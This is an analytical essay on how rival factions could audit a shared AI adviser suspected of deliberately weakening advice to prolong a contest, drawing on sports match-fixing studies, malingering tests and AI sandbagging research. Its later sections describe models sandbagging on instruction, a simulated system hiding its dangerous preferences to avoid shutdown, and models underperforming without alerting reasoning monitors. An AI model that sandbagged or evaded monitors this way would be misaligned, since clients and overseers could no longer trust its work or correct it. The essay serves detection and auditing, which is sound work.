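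Duggan and Levitt collected over 32,000 bouts from 1989 to 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 per cent of wrestlers would finish with eight wins and 19.6 per cent with seven. Instead, 26.0 per cent finished with eight and only 12.2 per cent with seven. This imbalance was suspicious because it favoured the result that paid. Somebody who only counted near-even records would have missed it, because the two results are equally close to level and together made up 38.2 per cent of records, slightly below the 39.2 per cent expected from chance.

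On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess remained when Duggan and Levitt compared each bout with other meetings between the same two men, so a difference in skill could not explain it. A fix turns an even chance into a certain win, so fixing half of these bouts would account for the whole excess. But the excess might also come from effort, since a wrestler with more at stake may try harder.

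To separate the two explanations, they looked at the next bout between the same two wrestlers. A wrestler who had won when he needed to was about 10 percentage points more likely to lose that bout than he was in the pair's surrounding meetings. After that, the results returned to normal. Wrestlers who had needed a win and failed to get it showed no such dip. Repayment of a favour, unlike effort, explains this pattern.

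The excess wins also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-fixing, and when the opponent was competing for a prize of his own. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the men named as corrupt met and one needed the win, he was 26 percentage points more likely to win than in their other bouts. Bouts involving wrestlers named as clean showed no significant change.

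Factions could adapt the comparison with periods of press scrutiny by announcing that an outside auditor will review every answer for the next three months, then checking whether the advice to whoever is ahead improves. If it does, the earlier, worse advice would be hard to attribute to incapacity, although the developer might have updated the system in the meantime. The rematch test would not carry over, because an adviser that balances the contest has no favours to repay.

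### Draws among Soviet chess players

A chess draw gives each player half a point, and agreeing to one early also gives them most of the day to rest. After the Second World War, Western players complained that Soviet masters in international tournaments drew with one another on purpose to save their strength for games against foreigners. Strong players of similar ability often draw anyway, so the number of draws could not show whether the Soviet players were doing it deliberately.

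Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, used the Soviet national championships as a comparison, because many of the same masters played one another there but had no foreigners to keep out. Allowing for the players' ratings, they found that results in the international qualifying tournaments were consistent with collusion over draws and inconsistent with ordinary competition. They also simulated the Candidates tournaments, whose winners earned the right to challenge the world champion. Soviet players won all of these tournaments in the simulated period. The simulated probability of that sweep was 60 per cent if the Soviets colluded and 25 per cent if they did not.

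The sweep alone therefore favours collusion by only 2.4 to 1, so most of the evidence has to come from comparing individual games. The estimated probability of a sweep under collusion also changed as the work developed. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006), a university account of an earlier version, put it at more than three in four.

*Calculating Collusion* (2010), a post on a blog about the history of the world championship, criticizes the ratings that Moul and Nye used in their study of the 1953 Candidates tournament. Moul and Nye had estimated that the American Samuel Reshevsky had a 27 per cent chance of winning if everyone played fairly and 8 per cent if the Soviets colluded. Their ratings placed Reshevsky first, ahead of Vasily Smyslov, although Smyslov had won four of their post-war games, drawn nine and lost none. The ratings also made the Swede Gideon Stahlberg the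 equal of three leading Soviet players, and he finished last. The post suggests that Soviet and non-Soviet players met too rarely for anyone to put them on one scale. It concludes that there may have been collusion but that Moul and Nye's study doesn't show it.

The criticism matters for any estimate of how often two rivals should draw. Armies fight each other far less often than Soviet and Western grandmasters played, so estimates of the armies' relative strength would be less reliable.

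The same blog describes a tournament where the evidence depends little on ratings. In 1952, five Soviet players entered a qualifying event at Saltsjöbaden in Sweden and took the top five places. All ten games between them were draws. The chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000 if such players normally drew half their games, and about 1 in 35 if they drew 70 per cent. The length of the games is stronger evidence, since nine of the ten were over within 22 moves. Alexander Kotov, who won the event, drew with his four compatriots in 20 moves or fewer but attacked most of the foreigners hard. An observer could see that the players had stopped trying, which a list of results would not have shown.

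### Basketball favourites that win by too little

Point shaving in basketball looks more like balancing, because a player on the stronger team underperforms and the game ends closer than it should. Bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which the favourite is expected to win. A bet on the underdog pays if the favourite wins by less than the spread. A bribed player on the favourite can miss a few shots and earn money for the gambler who paid him, and his team can still win.

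In 2006, the economist Justin Wolfers looked for signs of point shaving in 44,120 American college basketball games. He assumed that honest winning margins would be spread evenly around the bookmakers' figure, so a team favoured by 14 points should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. Strong favourites won by the smaller margins too often, and Wolfers inferred that about 6 per cent of them had shaved points. *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of the debate that followed, puts his estimate at roughly 500 games over 16 seasons. *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?* (Gregory, 2017) notes that Wolfers called the result only prima facie evidence.

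Dan Bernhardt and Steven Heston replied by looking for the same pattern where point shaving was implausible. They first compared 4,350 games in which the spread had widened before play began with 4,956 in which it had stayed the same or narrowed. A widening spread suggests that money was going to the favourite, whereas a gambler who had bribed the favourite would bet against it. The pattern was very similar in both groups, according to the University of Illinois' *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*. They then looked at games between lesser teams, for which Las Vegas bookmakers offered no bets, and used ratings of the teams' strength to estimate the expected margin. Again, favourites won by slightly less than expected more often than by slightly more.

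*Point Shaving in College Basketball* (Bernhardt and Heston, 2010) concluded that teams trying to win explained the data better than corruption did. A team with a small lead near the end holds the ball because an upset is less likely when both sides take fewer shots. This protects the win but makes a larger margin less likely. A team that is far ahead doesn't need to do this, so its lead can keep growing.

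In *Basketball scoring patterns*, Gregory (2018) tested this explanation with a model of teams that care only about winning. He used the first halves of 5,258 games, when the clock matters little, to estimate how teams search for shots, and then simulated the second halves. The simulated teams never shaved points, yet Wolfers's method indicated point shaving in roughly 7 per cent of games with the biggest favourites. When he made the simulated teams ignore the score and maximise their points, the apparent point shaving nearly disappeared. Real teams do adjust to the score. In the last five minutes, each extra point of lead lengthened the favourite's possessions by about 0.23 seconds and shortened the underdog's by about 0.29.

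The expected margin can be biased as well. In *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving*, Borghesi, Paul and Weinbach found that the combined score of both teams fell just under the bookmakers' figure more often than just over it. Gamblers prefer to bet on high scores, so bookmakers set the figure a little too high. A faction that takes its expected lead from a betting market or excited supporters could fall short of it for a similar reason.

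Some evidence supports Wolfers's claim. Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, found that the statistical signs of point shaving grew with the incentive to cheat and were not significant in post-season games, when the incentive falls. This kind of comparison made the sumo study persuasive. According to the review of the debate, however, teams trying to win could largely explain these results too, and most later studies refuted Wolfers's claim.

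College players do shave points, however. In January 2026, federal prosecutors charged 26 people over an alleged scheme in which more than 39 college players fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games, usually for $10,000 to $30,000 a game. *Former NCAA players and fixers charged over rigged basketball games, prosecutors say* (The Independent, 2026) describes a case based on bribes, bets and text messages, and does not mention unusual margins. The alleged fixers mainly recruited players on losing teams, according to Sports Illustrated's *20 College Basketball Players Indicted in Federal Point-Shaving Case*, so a search among strong favourites would probably have missed most of these games. One fixer, Jalen Smith, was sentenced to six years in prison (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*).

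For a faction with an AI adviser, the main lesson from basketball is to measure the chance of winning rather than the size of the lead. Advice to hold the ball narrows the margin but raises the chance of winning, so its shortfall is zero. An army that judged its adviser by territory gained or enemy losses would see its lead shrink after similarly good advice and might wrongly conclude that the adviser was holding back.

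### Honest advice can level a contest

An adviser that gives both sides its best help will often narrow the gap between them. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. North has a strength of 8 and South has 2, so North's chance is 0.80. If good advice adds 5 to each, the strengths become 13 and 7, and North's chance falls to 0.65. The gap between their chances halves from 0.60 to 0.30, although both sides received equally valuable advice. If advice instead doubled each side's strength, North's chance would stay at 0.80. Which case is more realistic depends on whether the adviser mainly supplies knowledge that one side already has.

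Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues tested advice on beginners and experts in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances that Meta's CICERO plays well. They turned CICERO into an adviser. Forty-one people played in twelve games alongside CICERO itself, and on every turn the researchers randomly assigned each person to receive suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither. They then estimated how much each kind of advice contributed to a player's gain or loss of supply centres.

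*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) reports that complete beginners who received both kinds of advice performed about as well as experienced players. Beginners are normally eliminated early, but in five games where they had both kinds, only one was eliminated and the other four finished with more supply centres than they started with. The study covered only twelve games, and its estimates rely more on gains in individual turns than on final results, but nobody had designed the adviser to favour weaker players.

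The players' own choices probably contributed to the levelling. Beginners accepted 32.6 per cent of the suggested moves and experienced players only 6.4 per cent. If North's veteran generals ignore most of the adviser's suggestions while South's new recruits follow a third of them, South will gain more even when both sides get equally good advice. An auditor should therefore score the suggestions themselves. An auditor who scored the armies' moves would blame the adviser for good suggestions that the leader rejected.

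An honest adviser that serves both armies can also prevent decisive chances from arising. If it can explain how to encircle an army, it can also explain how to avoid encirclement, and it will do so if South asks. When both sides prepare well, neither leaves many openings, so the result may be a long stalemate even though every answer to both armies had a shortfall of zero.

### Checking the advice at decisive moments

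A stronger test ignores the final result and checks whether shortfalls cluster when the recipient is about to win. Honest levelling gives no reason to expect that pattern. Duggan and Levitt used a similar test in their sumo study, checking whether wrestlers won too often when an eighth win was at stake rather than too often in general.

The auditor first has experts search the client's archive for decisive moments, when the client was ahead and had an option that would have made victory much more likely. The experts must judge the position alone, before anyone reads the advice or learns how the battle ended. If they started from battles the client failed to win, they would collect the cases where the advice was bad, and any adviser would look guilty. Graders then mark each answer as poor if it falls short by more than a limit fixed in advance.

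A rate of poor advice means little until the auditor knows what an honest adviser's rate would be. The best test is to compare moments when the client was near victory with moments when the client was behind but had an equally powerful option, such as a counter-attack that could reverse the war. An adviser too weak to find bold plans would miss them in both cases, while one steering toward stalemate would find them when the client was behind, at least until they gave the client a large lead. The auditor should match the two groups of moments for difficulty and check whether the client's own fear of escalation justified any restraint near victory.

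This is less rigorous than changing the position and asking again, because nobody controls how the two kinds of moment differ. But it uses real questions that the adviser answered without any sign of a test. The auditor can also use the archive to find the questions most worth replaying with the lead reversed.

### How many decisive moments it takes

Suppose an honest adviser gives poor advice at 20 per cent of decisive moments, and a balancer does so at 50 per cent. North wants no more than a 1 per cent chance of accusing an honest adviser, which statisticians call a one-sided 1 per cent level. It also wants a 90 per cent chance of catching the balancer, which they call 90 per cent power. The number of moments it needs is approximately

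n = [(2.326 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the honest rate, p₁ is the balancer's rate, and 2.326 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for 1 per cent and 90 per cent. With rates of 0.2 and 0.5, the formula gives [(0.930 + 0.641) / 0.3]², or 27.4, so North needs 28 decisive moments. If the balancer gives poor advice at only 30 per cent of them, the formula gives [(0.930 + 0.587) / 0.1]², or 230.4, so North needs 231.

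An adviser can reach the 30 per cent rate by spoiling one in eight of the answers it would otherwise get right. A faction with five decisive moments a year would collect 28 in less than six years but would need 46 years to collect 231. The contest could therefore easily end before there are enough decisive moments to detect subtle balancing.

These figures assume that North already knows the honest rate. If it has to estimate that rate from an equal number of comparison moments, it needs more than twice as many of each kind:

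| Balancer's rate of poor advice | Decisive moments if the honest rate is known to be 20% | Moments of each kind if North must estimate the honest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 64 |
| 40% | 61 | 135 |
| 30% | 231 | 486 |

The formula also slightly underestimates the number of moments needed when samples are small. By exact calculation, North could use 30 decisive moments and raise the alarm at 12 or more poor answers. An honest adviser would give that many just under 1 per cent of the time, and the 50 per cent balancer would do so 90 per cent of the time.

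Decisive moments in the same campaign are not fully independent, because an adviser that misjudges a river crossing may repeat the error all summer. If moments come in groups of five and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, North needs 1.8 times as many moments, or about 50 instead of 28.

Screening many clients brings back the problem of selection. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a company that checks 1,000 honest advisers should expect ten false alarms. It could instead set the rate at 1 in 100,000 for each adviser and expect to accuse an honest one only once in a hundred such screenings. That would raise the requirement from 28 decisive moments to 62, a modest increase for a threshold 1,000 times stricter.

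Testing final results is much less efficient. Suppose evenly matched rivals would normally draw 60 per cent of their contests, and an adviser raises that to 80 per cent. Detecting the difference would take about 69 contests at the same significance level and power. Few rivals fight that many wars, and the auditor would also have to know that the draw rate without steering was 60 per cent.

### Putting both sides' records together

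When two rivals share an adviser, each has only part of the evidence. Suppose each army has had 15 decisive moments. An army then needs at least 8 poor answers before it can raise the alarm with less than a 1 per cent chance of a false one, and a 50 per cent balancer gives that many only half the time. If the armies pool their records, they have 30 moments, enough to catch the same balancer 90 per cent of the time. If North has had 7 poor answers and South 6, neither can raise the alarm alone, but their total of 13 exceeds the 12 needed for the pooled record.

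The combined record can also show whether the adviser is balancing the contest or favouring one side, which North's decisive moments alone cannot. If North had received 11 of the 13 poor answers, that would suggest the adviser favours South. A 7 to 6 split suggests that it holds back whoever is about to win.

Rivals will not want to show each other their plans, and the decisive moments are the most sensitive part of the record. Each side would also suspect the other of leaving out awkward answers. Competition law also often restricts what companies can tell their rivals about their plans.

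The losing army benefits from an adviser that balances the contest, which makes the adviser harder to expose. If bad advice lowers North's chance of winning by 0.30, South's chance rises by 0.30, so South has no reason to expose the adviser until it takes the lead itself. By then North is behind and benefits from the adviser, so it no longer wants an investigation. The rivals are most likely to agree to an audit before the contest begins, when neither knows who will be ahead and both want to avoid paying for an endless war.

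They could appoint a neutral auditor at that point and give it records that neither would show the other. Each side would deposit every question and answer within a day, along with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the text. The developer's log would show whether any answers were missing. The auditor would wait until a plan was out of date before grading the advice about it. One team could grade North's record and another South's, so no grader saw both sides' plans. The auditor would publish only the counts of poor answers.

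The developer already holds both records, so it could run the test without anyone's agreement. But it may also profit from a long contest, so its result would reassure few people unless an outsider could repeat the test. A neutral auditor has a milder version of the same problem. It learns both armies' secrets, and if they pay it by the year, it too earns more from a long war. A fixed fee would remove that motive. The auditor would also have less room to find whatever suited it if the rules for choosing decisive moments were published before the contest started.

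An auditor that serves many pairs of rivals could combine their records too. A faction with only five decisive moments might then learn about its adviser from a thousand moments in other clients' contests, provided that all the clients used the same version of the system. The combined records would show how the adviser usually behaves, so they could miss a preference for stalemate that somebody had planted for one particular war.

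## Why deliberate underperformance is hard to prove

Suppose North and South pool their records and find far more poor answers near victory than an honest adviser should give. They now know that the adviser fails them when it matters most, but not that it does so on purpose. Anyone who accuses it of holding back has to establish four claims:

1. Better advice was available.
2. The adviser could have produced it.
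3. When it answered, the adviser had that advice, or could tell that it was better than the advice it gave.
4. It withheld the advice because of the effect on the contest.

Doubts about the four claims compound. An investigator who is 80 per cent sure of each claim, assuming the ones before it are true, should be only 41 per cent sure of the whole accusation. To be 90 per cent sure of the accusation, she would need to be about 97 per cent sure of each claim.

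### From a poor answer to a hidden ability

To show that better advice was available, an accuser needs another plan, perhaps from a comparable AI model, and experts who rank it above the adviser's without knowing where either came from. Unless the experts rank the plans before the battle and weigh the client's priorities as the client does, the other plan may look better only because of hindsight or because they ignored those priorities. Even then, they could misjudge the war, and often nobody will ever find out whether they did.

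Ability is harder to establish. Haroen and colleagues point out that researchers have to measure sandbagging against a capability they may not know. The most useful evidence is that the adviser gave advice on another occasion as good as the advice it is suspected of withholding. If it planned an encirclement for North last spring, when North was losing, it can evidently plan encirclements. But ability can be inconsistent. A model that finds the winning plan in one conversation out of fifty can in some sense produce it, though nobody should expect it to on a particular day. Models that were not sandbagging also improved under training in the auditing game, so a model that shows an ability late was not necessarily hiding it.

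The accuser can answer this by comparing how often the adviser proposes the plan in different situations. Suppose the adviser proposes the encirclement in 18 of 20 conversations when the description puts North behind, and in 3 of 20 when it puts North ahead. The first figure shows that the adviser can normally find the plan, and luck can't plausibly explain the difference.

Haroen and colleagues tested whether a model was willing to sandbag, which is easier than proving that it had done so. They gave the model harmless data-analysis questions and told it that the questions stood in for a dangerous skill. They also told it that it had answered ten correctly so far and that any model answering more than ten correctly would lose some of its abilities. Deliberate failure on the next question would show that the model was willing to sandbag, but not that it had sandbagged in any earlier test.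 A similar trial of North's adviser would reveal something about its tendencies, but nothing definite about the advice it gave last month.

### Knowing without acting

If a human adviser could state every fact behind a winning plan but didn't recommend it, that would look damning. It is weaker evidence against a language model, because models often fail to act on what they can state, even when they have no incentive to fail. For example, a model might correctly answer, in separate conversations, that the roads will carry North's troops, that South has left a flank open and that cutting South's supply line would end the campaign, and then tell North to hold.

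*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured this "knowing-doing gap" in a game where a model repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. The model first scored each option, based on the option's past results and how rarely the model had tried it, and then had to choose the one with the highest score. In its reasoning, the model identified the right option 89 per cent of the time, but it did not reliably choose it.

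*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models on factual questions about a situation and on what to do in it. The main source of error for every strong system tested was the gap between knowing the facts and choosing the right action. Some systems failed to combine the facts, and others followed irrelevant cues. One model read its situation almost perfectly, yet its performance rose by 16 points when the researchers told it what to aim for next. No amount of extra facts produced that improvement. An adviser could fail North in the same way if it knew everything about the open flank but never considered trying to cut off South's army.

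Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found that a model's internal activity can distinguish hazards that its answers miss. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, and its answers caught only 65 of the hazards. They then trained a probe on the model's internal activity to distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones. Given a random case of each kind, the probe would rate the hazardous one higher 98.2 per cent of the time. The model's answers missed the other 79 hazards even though nobody had given it a reason to underperform.

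The probe's score of 98.2 per cent probably overstates how much information about hazards the model contained. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only which cases the doctor had written would score about 83 per cent. A probe also shows only that researchers can extract information from a model, not that the model uses it.

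If an adviser genuinely struggles to turn what it knows into a plan, its advice should suffer whether its client is winning or losing. If it turns scattered facts into a bold plan only when its client, North, is behind, and the decisions are similarly complex, a general weakness does not explain the difference.

### The reason for holding back

Even if North could prove that the adviser knew about the encirclement, it would still have to prove why the adviser left it out. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff: someone intends an outcome if he wants it, believes that an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The paper notes that this definition does not require planning. On that reading, training that rewarded an adviser for repeat business might give it something like a desire for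 long contests. It is less clear that the adviser would believe its advice might prolong them. The paper acknowledges this difficulty for systems that learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without any model of what those actions cause.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the reasons for an agent's choices, and argues that researchers can infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. An auditor could apply this by removing a suspected reason and seeing whether the advice changes.

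Suppose the adviser told North to hold, either to keep the two sides balanced or, as the most likely innocent reason, to prevent deaths. To distinguish these motives, the auditor describes the same battlefield but adds that an armistice will begin in two days, on terms that nothing can now change, and asks how North could still cut off South's army. A balancing adviser no longer has a reason to conceal the encirclement, while one that wants to prevent deaths has a stronger reason to conceal it, because the deaths would now achieve nothing. The comparison fails if the adviser doubts the story.

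Asking the adviser for its reasons is less promising, since direct questioning revealed little in the audits for secret loyalties. Looking for preferences inside the model is also difficult. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried to determine whether a model's poor moves in a simple grid game came from false beliefs, inappropriate preferences or a failure to act on either. The paper's estimate of the model's preferences predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before the model had reasoned and 45.2 per cent afterwards. Because the estimate missed more than half the moves even in this game, the method is a poor basis for accusing an adviser of deliberately underperforming in a war.

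### Scoring below chance

Psychologists who assess people for feigned memory loss or blindness can establish the first three claims at once with a forced-choice test, in which the person must pick one of two answers to each question, guessing if necessary. Someone who cannot tell the answers apart will be right about half the time. Over 100 questions, a guesser would get 35 or fewer right less than 0.2 per cent of the time. A person who gets only 20 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

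A test score can show that somebody is feigning, but not why. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* treats the reasons as a separate question, which the assessor takes up afterwards. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* summarises a widely used set of criteria for malingering. These require a substantial external incentive, evidence from tests or from the person's own account, and a finding that no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition fully explains the behaviour.

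Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that many people who feign ignorance escape detection by deliberately answering at random, which gives the same score as honest ignorance. They asked 73 people to feign red-green colour blindness to find out whether patterns in their answers would reveal those who answered at random.

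In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli tried the below-chance test on three small language models. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10 per cent right. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, and each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the twelve scores fell below chance, and the lowest was 15.6 per cent.

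Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring options in the middle of the list, choosing E 31.8 per cent of the time and F 26.1 per cent. As a result, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E. Llama was choosing largely by position, which takes no knowledge of the right answer. Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when given an explicit method. When told to pick the least likely option, they scored below chance in seven of eight cases, with Qwen scoring 2.4 per cent in economics.

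Llama's preference might have come from the questions themselves, if their most tempting wrong answers tended to be in the middle. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, checked this by rotating the options on 2,000 questions. The preference was stronger in this test, and Llama chose E about half the time in both the original and the rotated order. It got 72.1 per cent right when the correct answer was E and 4.3 per cent when it was A. But Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3 per cent of individual questions, below the 50 per cent that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a fixed preference for positions. Only one model in these experiments tried to underperform, and it did so because the instructions explicitly told it to.

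Larger models do sometimes fall below chance. Gan and colleagues used four-option questions where D was correct 23.7 per cent of the time, less often than any other letter. Always answering D would score 23.7 per cent, so no strategy that ignores the questions has a lower expected score. Claude Opus 5, told to aim for 20 per cent of its ability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to aim for 30 per cent, both scored 1.2 per cent. They must have used their knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, though Gan and colleagues caution that this is "not a proof of intent". In this case the motive came from the instructions. A model can also underperform without scoring below chance. GPT-5.6, told to answer as a beginner, scored 32 per cent, with its answers spread across all four letters.

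### Why advice has no chance level

A forced-choice test is informative because guessing has a known expected score, such as 50 per cent with two options or 10 per cent with ten. When North asks what to do next, the adviser can propose countless plans, and nobody knows how good an ignorant adviser's plan would be. It might be reckless, or sensible but obvious, such as guarding the supply lines. An auditor therefore has no such baseline to compare the advice with. A balancing adviser also doesn't need to give terrible advice. Recommending the third-best plan is enough to make North miss the encirclement, and an honest adviser of modest ability might recommend the same plan.

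The auditor could create a chance level by asking the adviser which of two plans is better. Suppose experts have agreed on the better plan in 40 decisions where the client is ahead. An adviser that guessed would get about 20 right, with less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 12 or fewer. The bolder plan must be the better one in half the pairs, because otherwise an adviser that always preferred caution could score below chance without knowing anything about the decisions.

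A balancer could pass this test by choosing at random, like the people who feign colour blindness. It could also answer every pair honestly and still withhold plans in real use, because choosing between two listed plans is different from suggesting one that nobody has mentioned.

### Sandbagging as a rational choice

Another approach is to work out what scores a rational sandbagger would produce, then look for them. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) adapts the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with different payouts. In the paper's version, an AI system takes 50 safety tests and receives a higher score for a more dangerous response. The evaluators shut down or retrain the system if its total score reaches a limit; otherwise, it continues running for a further T′ rounds.

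The model makes strong assumptions. The system values dangerous acts exactly as much as the tests score them. It knows the limit, the length of its future freedom and the odds of each result from each action, and it plans perfectly. At any point in the tests, the value of its best strategy is then

V = R + P × T′ × μ

R is the reward the system can expect from the remaining tests, P is its chance of getting through them, and μ is the average reward from its favourite, most dangerous action. In one example, μ is 78.4, while the safest of the five available actions averages 2.4. If the limit is 200, using the favourite action three times will usually exceed it. If 100 free rounds follow, getting through the tests brings an expected reward of 7,840, so the system mostly takes the safest action and looks harmless. Nobody has to train it to sandbag, because the behaviour follows from its goal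 and the rules.

To tell such a system from an incapable one, Dyer and colleagues compare two probabilities for the scores it actually received:

f₁(scores) / f₀(scores)

f₀ is the probability that the best sandbagging strategy would produce the scores, and f₁ is the probability that a genuinely incapable system would. The calculation assumes that an incapable system always takes the safest action. A high ratio of f₁ to f₀ points to incapacity, and a low one to sandbagging. The calculation needs only the scores, not access to the system. For instance, the favourite action produces a score of 90 in 75 per cent of tests and the safest action does so in 1 per cent, so the favourite is 75 times as likely to produce a single 90.

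Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 systems of each kind for each setting. With a limit of 500, the test separated them almost perfectly, because a sandbagger could show some of its ability first. With a limit of 100 and 100 free rounds, the test was almost useless, because the sandbagger had to look weak from the start.

These simulations did not include a real AI system. Evaluators also have to know what the system believes about the rules. Dyer and colleagues accept that an advanced system might foresee the test and sandbag in some other way.

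The same reasoning could apply to an adviser that profits while a contest lasts, with victory in place of the limit. It would advise well until its client came close to winning, then hold back. This adviser should be easier to catch in one respect than a sandbagger facing a strict limit, because it has to show its ability whenever its client is behind. But genuine inability would be harder to model, since an adviser that was good at defence and poor at finishing battles could leave a very similar record.

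### The case against reading intent into models

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue that research on scheming AI repeats the mistakes of an earlier effort to teach apes language. They work at the AI Security Institute, which also ran the auditing game. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers reported feats such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

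Summerfield and colleagues argue that many claims about AI scheming rely on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that they describe models as "pretending" or "willing" without enough evidence. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although they could have been bad moves. A well-known sandbagging study used models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform, so its results may show only that models do as they are told.

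In another of their examples, which closely resembles North's case, a model working for a fictional company failed to tell auditors about an unethical request. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have interpreted the request as unethical. Similarly, an adviser that leaves out an encirclement may not have seen it as worth mentioning. They also compare a model to an actor, whose villainous roles are little evidence of his own desires. North's adviser might be playing a cautious staff officer because North's questions read like exercises from a military textbook.

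They do not conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and better experiments could answer most of their objections. An audit with reversed leads, placebo decisions and blind graders would address the complaints about anecdotes and controls, but not the objection to describing the adviser as wanting a stalemate.

A faction may only need to know whether the shortfall is systematic. If the advice is reliably worse whenever North is ahead, North can seek a second opinion at those moments, whatever the cause. Summerfield and colleagues offer an example that partly supports this. They write that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may have made a mistake, and that only a repeated pattern would suggest cheating. But a player who sees one line badly would also make the same wrong call repeatedly, so a pattern that rules out chance doesn't prove cheating.

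Intent still matters to the faction because it affects what the adviser will do next. A quirk of training will probably stay the same when the faction starts checking answers, but an adviser pursuing a stalemate may improve the answers it expects the faction to check and weaken others. Intent also matters to anyone deciding whether to sue the developer or report a fault.

### How far evidence moves a small suspicion

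The strength of an accusation depends on how common balancing is as well as on the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one adviser in a hundred balances, so the odds that an adviser is balancing start at 1 to 99. North's record shows that poor advice clusters near victory. Suppose every balancer would produce this pattern, and so would the tenth of honest advisers that are bad at finishing battles. The pattern is then ten times likelier if the adviser is balancing than if it is not, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent.

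A longer record of the same kind could rule out luck, but it would not raise this figure, because honest advisers that are bad at finishing battles would keep producing the same pattern. North needs evidence that distinguishes those advisers from balancers.

Suppose the auditor reverses the lead while leaving the decision unchanged, and the adviser again does worse when its client is ahead. If every balancer would repeat this pattern but only one in ten of the weak finishers would, 1 per cent of honest advisers fit both results. The combined evidence is then 100 times more likely if the adviser is balancing than if it is honest, and the probability that it is balancing rises to about 50 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, North would need evidence nearly 1,900 times more likely under balancing.

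| Share of advisers that balance | Evidence 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is right, since no one has documented an AI system keeping real rivals evenly matched. A client might start with a higher probability if the developer earned more from long contests or also served the rival. Two people who agree on all the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether the adviser underperformed deliberately.

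### What an auditor can do with a machine

Investigators have better tools for examining an AI adviser than a human one. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them, and can change one fact at a time. This allows the comparison between 18 proposals in 20 and 3 in 20, which nobody could make with a general or an ambassador. A human adviser remembers the first interview and prepares for the second, and nobody could rerun 1986 with Iraq winning the war to see whether the Reagan administration's conduct matched its denials.

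If North keeps a copy of the version that gave the disputed advice, several auditors can examine it independently, and South can repeat any test that it doesn't trust. They can also retrain one copy without changing the others. A client that uses the model over the internet can repeat its questions, but it cannot be sure that the developer hasn't changed the model since.

| What the auditor does | Access required | Who normally has it |
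|---|---|---|
| Asks the same question many times | Ordinary use | Any client |
| Reruns the exact version that gave the advice | A saved copy, or a developer that keeps the old version available | The developer, or anyone who saved a downloadable model |
| Retrains the model, disturbs its weights or reads its internal activity | The weights, suitable software and enough computing power | The developer, or any skilled user of a downloadable model |

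One detection method that Cacioli reviews adds random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt the underperformance while leaving much of the model's ability intact. An auditor without access to the weights may be able to read the model's written reasoning if the developer discloses it, but that reasoning can be false. Cacioli cites a study in which leading models, 16 to 36 per cent of the time, deliberately underperformed without alerting the systems that monitored their reasoning.

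Being able to examine a model's internals has not yet made its errors easy to correct. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 internal features associated with medical hazards, but strengthening the top 20 corrected none of the hazards the model had missed. Their most successful method pushed the model's internal state toward the pattern it showed when it caught a hazard. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but spoiled 4 of 65 correct answers. If an auditor altered an adviser this way and its advice did not improve, the auditor could not conclude that the adviser had already been giving its best advice.

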